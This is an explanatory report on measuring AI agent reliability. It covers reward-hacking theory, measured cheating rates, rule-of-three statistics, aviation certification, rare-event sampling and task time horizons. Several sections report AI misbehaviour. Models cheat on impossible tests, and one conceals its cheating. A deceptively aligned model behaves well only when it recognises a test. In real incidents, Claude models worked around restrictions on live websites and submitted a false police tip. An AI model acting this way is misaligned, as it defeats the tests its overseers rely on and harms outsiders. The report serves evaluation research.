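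The proof needs a different method from Skalse and colleagues', because a policy's value is not a linear function of the world model. The method is to examine small changes to a policy. If a change raises the value predicted by the model but lowers the real value, the model ranks two nearby policies wrongly. If no such change exists for any policy, the predicted and real values must put all policies in the same order.

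For finite sets of policies, the paper reports that no similar safety guarantee is available. Its counterexample has three policies: one that always earns the maximum reward, one that never earns any, and one in between. All world models rank these policies identically, so no safe model ranks them differently from reality. Even a very inaccurate model is therefore safe, so the example rules out a particular theorem but does not show that finite sets of policies are dangerous.

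The paper's most practical result allows small mistakes. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let τ be the largest gap in value that people are willing to overlook, and let η be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next, taken over every state and action. The model and reality cannot rank two policies in opposite orders by more than τ each, provided that the agent plans no further ahead than

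H = [1 + τ + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/η)] / 2 steps.

If τ is 1 and η is 0.01, H is 11 steps. To plan 101 steps ahead, the agent needs a model 100 times more accurate.

Rare states matter because η is the model's largest error across all states and actions. If the model is completely wrong about one action in one rare state, η is 1 and H falls to two steps. The agent may never reach that state, so it could still behave well for much longer, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

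### Unmeasured qualities and extra tools

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) bases its argument on economics. It assumes that good work has several qualities, that evaluation covers only some of them, and that an agent divides limited effort among all of them in response to the evaluation. It proves that the agent then puts too little effort into the qualities that evaluation leaves out.

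The result depends on a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, that measures how much the agent is driven by the evaluation rather than the true objective. The agent's weight on an unevaluated quality is that quality's true importance multiplied by 1 − λ. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent gives these qualities too little weight, and concludes that it works less on them.

How much this matters depends on λ. Suppose a working repair and customer privacy are equally important, evaluation covers only the repair, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the repair and loses about 5% of the achievable value. With λ at 0.1, it spends 55% on the repair and loses about 0.1%. Reward hacking is inevitable in both cases by the paper's definition, but few people would worry about a 0.1% loss.

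Finite evaluation is also not enough by itself to cause the problem. The true objective in Wang and Huang's model is a single number, so a single overall score that matched it would cause no distortion. They argue that such a score measures only one dimension of quality and so leaves the rest uncontrolled, but the difficulty is making the score accurate.

Wang and Huang also claim that hacking gets worse "structurally and without bound" as agents receive more tools. Each tool and each pair of interacting tools adds at least one quality to check, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than this, the proportion of qualities it covers falls towards zero. This part of the argument is sound if its assumptions hold.

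Wang and Huang next rely on their first theorem to show that lower coverage means more distortion, but this does not follow from the theorem. The table tests the claim using their model, with λ at 0.5, equally important qualities, the same square-root rule, interactions between every pair of tools, and evaluators who cover five qualities per tool. In the fourth column, the reward for each covered quality equals its importance. In the last column, the total reward grows with the total number of qualities but still goes only to the covered ones.

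| Tools | Qualities | Share covered | Value lost, fixed reward per quality | Value lost, growing total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

With fixed rewards, the loss rises and then falls as evaluation covers a smaller share of the qualities. When evaluation covers almost nothing, it barely affects how the agent divides its effort, so the agent mostly follows the true objective. The loss keeps rising only if developers put more and more reward on the shrinking share. That could happen when developers train an agent hard on a few measurable outcomes, but it is a further assumption. Wang and Huang suggest testing this directly by giving the same model more tools and measuring how well it does on qualities outside the evaluation.

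### How often current models hack their tests

These theorems do not predict how often reward hacking happens. An agent with a hackable reward might cheat in every task or never discover how to cheat, so the rate has to be measured in experiments.

One common test for reward hacking gives a model a task with no honest solution, so it can appear to succeed only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates for two such tests, one with impossible coding problems and the other with impossible tasks on a computer's graphical interface. Anthropic ran each test with and without a prompt that discouraged hacking, and kept the tests separate from its training environments.

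| Test | Model | Hacking rate without the prompt | Hacking rate with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible interface tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Impossible interface tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The newer model, Mythos Preview, hacked less often in every comparison, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding problems when the prompt discouraged it. Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the interface tasks with that prompt than without it. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 attempts, and in a test that small, a gap between 45.0% and 37.5% would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

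These rates should be much lower in ordinary use, where most tasks have an honest solution. If one task in a hundred is impossible and the agent cheats on 20% of those, it cheats on one task in 500, plus any solvable tasks it cheats on. At ten million tasks a day, the impossible tasks alone would still produce 20,000 cases of cheating a day. These range in severity from a faked test result that a developer notices at once to a hidden fault in a payment system.

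METR (2026) found extensive cheating on tasks that were not designed to be impossible. In June it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and recorded its highest cheating rate for any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited faults in the test setup, found hidden solutions, and tried to conceal what it had done.

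The cheating made it hard to measure what the model could do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. The model must have cheated often on the longer tasks for the scoring rule to make so much difference.

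This evidence supports the view that reward hacking is common, but it does not support Proposition 5's explanation that developers miss these cases because they are too rare to sample. Developers have built tests in which models hack in a large share of attempts. The more immediate problem is that training has not removed a behaviour developers already know about.

Measured rates may also become harder to interpret. METR warns that future models could show far fewer problems because they have learned to evade detection, and that checking this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. A falling rate is good evidence of progress only if evaluators can show that they would still catch the cheating.

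## How much testing it takes to rule out rare failures

Even evaluators who catch every failure need a very large number of tests to show that a serious failure is rare. Software engineers calculated how many in the early 1990s, mainly for aircraft, and concluded that testing alone could not give them the confidence they wanted. AI developers can run tests much faster and can use newer methods to estimate small probabilities from fewer samples, but these methods rely on assumptions that ordinary testing doesn't require.

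### The rule of three

Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes records with probability p on each task, independently of the other tasks. The probability that it completes n tasks without a wrongful deletion is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a value of p would make this clean record less than 5% likely, we can rule it out with 95% confidence. The largest value that we cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

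The rule of three says that if an agent completes n tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and gave it for samples of more than 30. An agent that completes 200 tasks without a failure could still fail on up to 1.5% of tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tasks without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99% replaces the 3 with 4.6. If the agent fails once during the test, the 3 becomes 4.7 at 95% confidence.

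An agent that only just meets the standard will probably not pass this test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing three million tasks without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it needs a true failure rate of about one in 58 million.

The 95% limit is deliberately cautious, so a company that treats it as an estimate can make a bad decision. Take the earlier agent that earns $500 per task but could cause a $1 billion loss. After three million clean tasks, the limit of one in a million implies an expected loss of $1,000 per task, so the company should not use the agent. But if the company began by considering every failure rate equally likely, Bayes' rule gives an average rate of one in three million. The expected loss is then $333, and the agent is worth using. Another common prior for people with no information halves that loss. *The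 Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against both treating the limit as an estimate and relying on priors that assume no information. It recommends putting all the available information into the prior and using the full range of uncertainty that results.

### Why testing was not enough for aircraft

The usual requirement for critical systems in passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. The requirement is not excessive, because each aircraft has many critical systems.

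Littlewood and Strigini then calculated how much testing would justify it. If software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and we had no prior opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

The software must therefore run for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure before it has an even chance of running another 10⁹ hours without one. The formula also applies to tasks. After three million tasks without a failure, a coding agent has only a 23% chance of completing the next ten million without one. In the earlier example, the agent handled ten million tasks in a day.

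A strong prior belief could make up the difference, but nearly all the confidence would then come from that belief rather than from the tests. Someone who tests software for 1,000 hours and then expects it to run for a million hours without failing must have expected about that from the start. A developer's track record cannot justify so strong a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, similar reasoning gives the next product a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, which is 90% after eight successes. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and new AI models often differ from their predecessors in training and abilities.

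*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

Finding and repairing faults does not shorten testing enough, because the common faults appear first and each of the others takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from test data on six programs and estimated that finding just the last fault engineers had to remove would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a new period of running without failures after each repair. AI developers have the same problem whenever they retrain a model.

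However, AI developers can collect trials much faster. The aircraft software Butler and Finelli considered handles ten inputs a second for hours. They calculated that a system with one input a month could be tested to the same standard in 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. At ten million tasks a day, a coding agent would complete three million tests in about seven hours.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test set-up and how results were judged had become more important. Judging results is a serious difficulty when testing a coding agent, because people are too slow to check millions of them. If the company uses an automated judge that misses half of all wrongful deletions, a clean record supports only the weaker limit of 6/n.

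### What aviation does instead

Regulators do not require manufacturers to show by testing that software meets the 10⁻⁹ figure. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains where the figure comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying for 33 years accumulates about 10⁷ hours, and each aircraft has around 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of these is to occur in the life of the fleet, each condition can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

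For software, manufacturers instead follow a standard that aims at correctness. The version Rushby describes, DO-178B, has 66 objectives for the most critical software and 28 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. For example, manufacturers must review their designs and trace every requirement to the code and tests.

Aircraft design provides further protection. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells manufacturers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. They do this with backups, separation between systems and safety margins. Under the guidance, calculated probabilities supplement engineering judgement but do not replace it.

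This approach has a very good record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed a weakness in the approach, because the flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The record alone also cannot establish the required rate. Rushby points out in *Explaining Certification* that 10⁸ hours of flight by the Airbus A320 family support a claimed catastrophic failure rate no better than about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

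Rushby explains the remaining confidence by arguing that evidence of correctness can make it likely that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never have a safety failure. If a program has a 90% chance of being perfect, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs. It is believable that a short program that blocks every delete command is probably perfect, but much less believable for a language model, which chooses its words partly at random and gives some probability to an enormous range of answers.

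Fail-safe design is easier to apply to AI systems. If an agent wrongly deletes a database once in 1,000 tasks, and the backup fails once in 1,000 attempts to restore it, a permanent loss occurs once in a million tasks. A company can check each rate with about 3,000 failure-free trials, instead of the three million needed to check the combined rate directly. But the calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for any version. Similarly, an agent may make its worst mistakes in badly kept projects, where the backups are also most likely to be broken.

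### How rare is rare enough

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often people use a system and how much harm each failure does. If a company can accept an average of k failures in N uses, the rate has to be below k/N. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 3N/k trials without a failure. The table gives examples, all but the last for an agent that handles ten million tasks a day.

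| Failure | Tasks in a year | Acceptable average per year | Highest acceptable rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked test result that a developer soon notices | 3.65 billion | 1 million | 1 in 3,650 | 11,000 |
| Deletion that the company can reverse | 3.65 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 3.65 million | 11 million |
| Loss of the only copy of a database | 3.65 billion | 0.01 | 1 in 365 billion | 1.1 trillion |
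| Loss of the only copy, in a company that uses the agent rarely | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

An average of 0.01 failures a year means about a 1% chance of a failure in a given year. Demonstrating a rate that low always takes 300 times as many trials without a failure as there are uses in the year. Running the 1.1 trillion trials in the third row at ten million a day would take 300 years. Ordinary testing can therefore rule out frequent failures and many moderately rare ones, but it cannot give high confidence that a widely used system will avoid a disaster. The company in the last row has an easier problem, but the developer of its agent has to consider every company that uses the same model.

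### Sampling where failures are common

Evaluators can use fewer samples if they draw them from an altered system that fails more often, and then correct for the difference. This method is called importance sampling. If the altered system is 100,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each such answer counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered system are harmful, and each of the 50 has this weight. The estimated failure rate of the original system is then 50/500 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. Like sampling only from projects without backups, this avoids Proposition 5's minimum.

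Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this method to five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first gave the models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

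Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more common by altering the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They then needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling requires, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Even with that reduction, the third row of the table would require more than 50 billion trials. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar requests.

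Importance sampling assumes that the altered system can produce every kind of failure that the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered system gives too little probability to some failures, they receive enormous weights on the few occasions when they appear, which makes the estimate unstable. In a small sample they may not appear at all. If half of an agent's wrongful deletions come from misread file names, and the altered agent deletes files only on purpose, evaluators will usually get about half the true rate and see no sign of the error in their results.

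The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, studied rare inputs instead of rare answers. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* estimated how often random text would lead a small model to choose a particular next token. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never have found an example. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

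ARC also tested a method that does not need to find any example of the failure. It splits the model's final activations into two parts and combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input. Tens of thousands of inputs provide billions of artificial cases this way. The method assumes the two parts are independent. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

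ARC is still interested in such methods because some failures may be practically impossible to find. It gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone can easily estimate the probability of that code by treating the codes as random. ARC's experiments covered only single tokens and text whose tokens were independent, which is very different from an agent carrying out a plan.

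### Reaching a failure in stages

Several newer methods break a rare failure into a series of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million failure can be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance of happening once the previous step has. At each step, evaluators keep the samples closest to failure and continue from copies of them. They then estimate the probability of failure by multiplying the fractions of samples that get through each step. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this approach to a model's activations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a related one to unfinished answers, sampling mostly from the most informative ones.

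These methods assume that evaluators can measure how close a sample is to failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns this measure from a model's internal representations instead of having people design it by hand. In a test on misread handwritten digits, its error was 400 to 500 times smaller than the traditional method's. For attempts to get past a language model's safeguards, the paper reports an average error of 2.6% when at least one user in 1,000 is hostile. However, the reference values in that test were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger.

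The largest reported gain comes from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* by Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026). They estimated how often a small model that writes children's stories would write something very hard to read. Their method cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and is more likely to keep the new version if it is harder to read. After many repetitions, a correction like the one in importance sampling converts the results into probabilities for the original model. They compared this with ordinary sampling of 4.2 million passages, which took about as much computing. In their conference slides, they put the improvement at 10⁸.

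A gain of that size would reduce 1.1 trillion trials to about 11,000, but there is no reason to expect the same gain when the failure is the loss of a database. Readability changes gradually, so the method can move towards difficult text through many small edits, whereas an agent either deletes the database or does not. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that all-or-nothing failures like this need a substitute score that varies smoothly and closely tracks the real one. They also found that their estimates for the rarest texts might change substantially with longer runs, although the order of magnitude was probably right.

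All these samplers also need someone to define the failure in advance, precisely enough for a program to recognise it. The rule of three needs no such definition, because three million clean tasks put an upper limit on the rate of any failure the evaluators would have noticed, including ones nobody had thought of.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another approach is to measure moderately rare risks and extrapolate to rarer ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured the probability that each of several hundred queries would produce a harmful answer, then used the ten riskiest to forecast the risk from the worst query in a much larger set.

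Their method assumes that if we write the highest probability in a set of queries as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If this continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem from tests in which no query had produced a harmful answer.

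Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. They made forecasts for sets of queries up to about 1,000 times the size of the sets they tested.

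The forecast works only if the ten riskiest queries are representative of the far tail. If a model behaves dangerously only when a query contains a particular phrase, and none of the tested queries does, the forecast will miss the danger. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, but they note that people may use a model in new ways and that attackers adapt their requests to it.

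### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. ARC describes a deceptively aligned model, which would look for clues about whether it was in training and behave well only if it was. Even without any plan to deceive, a model may have learned to be more careful in situations that look like tests, because its developers rewarded good behaviour in similar situations.

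Test results could be very misleading if an agent can tell when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises all but one in 10,000 of its tests and always behaves well in those it recognises, but wrongly deletes records in one in 10,000 of the tasks it believes are real. In three million tests, it would mistake only 300 for real tasks, so it would have a 97% chance of a perfect record. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, but the true rate in use would be 100 times higher. At ten million tasks a day, the agent would wrongly delete records about 1,000 times a day.

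If u is the fraction of tests that the agent fails to recognise as tests, the correct limit is 3/(nu). Evaluators who do not know u have no useful limit, however large n is. Asking the model which tests it recognised is unreliable, because a model that tries to conceal its cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, could also avoid mentioning that it had recognised a test.

ARC proposes sampling from a distribution wide enough to include, with some small probability, anything the model could meet in use. Evaluators could then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour on that distribution, even if they never drew a convincing example of real use. This would need much better methods than the ones ARC has tested. A more practical step is to build tests from records of real tasks, which makes the tests harder to distinguish from real use. But if a test has to include live websites and databases to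 be convincing, a failure in the test can do real damage.

### What developers claim, and what they found late

Anthropic describes the remaining risk in words instead of failure rates. For example, it rates the chance that it missed a severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". Tests can support a claim about pervasive problems fairly easily if the model does not hide them. A tendency that appears in 1% of tasks has a 95% chance of showing up within 300 tests. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks would probably not appear in 300,000 tests, but it would still happen every day in wide use. The "very unlikely" rating could therefore be justified and still give no assurance about such rare failures.

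Public use provides a much larger sample than any test, and METR gave some weight to Claude Opus 4.6's weeks of use without a major incident. Three weeks at ten million tasks a day is 210 million tasks. If nobody sees a failure in that many tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 70 million, but this limit covers only failures that somebody would have noticed by then.

Some unintended actions by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked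 the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and related press reports.

A delay like this weakens any argument from a clean record. If failures can take two months to come to light, the most recent two months of apparently safe use are weak evidence. At ten million tasks a day, that period covers 600 million tasks. It is also unlikely that anyone would have defined the false tip as a failure in advance, so a rare-event sampler would probably not have been set up to detect it.

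Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This prevents tests from harming outsiders, but it also makes the tests less like real use and may make them easier for a model to recognise.

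## Tasks made of many subtasks

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most of its long tasks. Suppose a billing repair takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability p independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the repair. The probability that the whole repair succeeds is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the agent succeeds about 37% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs a p of about 10⁻⁵, 100 times lower. Doubling the number of steps squares the probability of success, so the agent with p = 0.001 would complete a 2,000-step repair only about 14% of the time.

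Nayebi's theorems do not contain this argument, because their results depend on the number of objectives, not the number of steps. An agent that takes a thousand steps toward the same four objectives has a thousand chances to make a mistake, even though the extra steps give people nothing more to communicate.

The formula also depends heavily on the steps failing independently. Suppose one project in a thousand is so badly maintained that every step fails, and no step fails in the others. Each step still fails 0.1% of the time, but 99.9% of repairs succeed. If every repair instead contained exactly one mistake, none would succeed. Only the union bound holds in all these cases, and it guarantees a 99% success rate for 1,000 steps if p is at most 10⁻⁵.

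### Failures of competence and failures of alignment

An agent that misreads an error message and edits the wrong file has made a competence error. If it replaces the tests with a file that always reports success, that is an alignment failure, because the agent is no longer pursuing what the company wants.

Mistakes of competence matter most when the steps form a chain. A single mistake can spoil all the work in a 1,000-step repair, whereas in a series of 1,000 separate repairs it spoils only one. A wrongful deletion does the same damage in both cases, so the risk depends on the total number of steps on which the agent could delete something. Such a deletion can also happen in a repair that otherwise succeeds, so a high success rate on long tasks does not imply a low rate of misaligned actions.

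Most measurements of long tasks count successes, so they are mainly evidence about competence. Cheating is an exception because evaluators have to decide how to score it. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on that choice.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR measures the length of a task in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

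METR usually reports a model's time horizon at 50% success, but it also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which it predicts that the model will succeed four times in five. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced both measures and found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but that both doubled about every seven months.

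Progress has since become faster. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours in METR's data, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the earlier ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the 80% horizon is about 7 to 10 hours.

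The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

Agents also do worse when nobody can check success automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure from real internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the extrapolated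 horizons from a general index of model ability, so part of the gap may come from that estimate. Still, an agent may be less reliable on a company's own untidy projects than on METR's tasks.

### The half-life model

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. People who need that much reliability have to extrapolate from horizons measured at lower success rates.

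Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The agent's 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours completes half of its 40-hour tasks and a quarter of its 80-hour tasks. We would expect this pattern if tasks were long chains of subtasks and agents rarely recovered from a mistake.

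The constant rate implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But Kwa and colleagues found ratios from a sixth to a quarter, all below a third.

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a newer analysis in which the rate of failure falls during a task. If T is the 50% horizon, this analysis puts the probability of completing a task of length t at

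2 to the power −(t/T)ᵏ.

When k = 1, the failure rate is constant. Estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Compared with a constant failure rate, a k below 1 means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones. The table shows what this implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
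|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

An agent that can do a week's work half the time may therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes. That length is very uncertain. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the one with k = 0.6 but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach 40 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon does with k = 1, and about three years after with k = 0.6.

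A falling failure rate across tasks does not show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure per hour, and half are easy, with a 1% chance. The agent completes about 75% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, it would then complete only about 5% of ten-hour tasks, but it completes about 45%, nearly all of them easy. Its failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that horizon curves like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

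Zhao also tested whether the same steps become harder when they are part of a longer task. In four experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for much of the effect. The compounding formula therefore overestimates the probability of success if evaluators measure p on short tasks. If p rose from 0.001 to 0.002 in a 1,000-step task, the probability of success would fall from 37% to 14%.

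The time a task takes a human is also a rough measure of how many steps it involves. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. If every minute of a task carried the same risk of failure, difficulty would rise within that range too, so the half-life is better as a rule of thumb than as an explanation of why agents fail.

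### Random errors and consistent ones

What developers can do about an agent's errors depends on whether it makes the same ones each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separated errors into bias, which stays the same when a model repeats a task, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

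Suppose two agents each get 20% of decisions wrong. One always makes the same wrong choice on the same fifth of the decisions, so all its error is bias. The other has a 20% chance of getting each decision wrong. If we score a right choice as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the second agent's average score on each decision is 0.8. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so 80% of its error is variance.

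Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less in others. This is some evidence that failures on long tasks are more like accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Higher error-incoherence on long tasks is weaker evidence that they are safe from wrong goals, because error-incoherence is only the share of total error that is random rather than due to bias. If total error rose from 10% to 40% while the share due to bias fell from 60% to 30%, the error due to bias would still double, from 6% to 12%. Random errors can also do the same damage as deliberate actions, such as deleting records. But they are easier to correct, since another attempt at the same step will probably not repeat them.

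### Catching and outvoting errors

The compounding formula assumes that every error is final. Software developers keep errors from being final by running tests after each change and undoing the changes that fail. If p = 0.001 and the tests catch 99% of mistakes, only about one step in 100,000 leaves an undetected error. The probability of completing 1,000 steps then rises from 37% to 99%, even though the agent is no more accurate. This works only for mistakes that the agent can undo, so it does not help if the agent deletes the only copy of a database.

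Voting can prevent some mistakes before they take effect. Suppose three copies of a model each choose the next step, each is wrong with probability 0.01, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

More votes reduce the error very quickly, as the table shows. The table assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong copies choose the same wrong answer.

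| Copies voting | Error per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Chance of completing 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | almost zero |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | almost zero |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.97% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 99.999% | 99% |

When a task grows from 1,000 steps to a million, keeping the success rate at 99% takes only four more copies. So if errors are independent, the number of steps is a much smaller obstacle than the compounding formula suggests.

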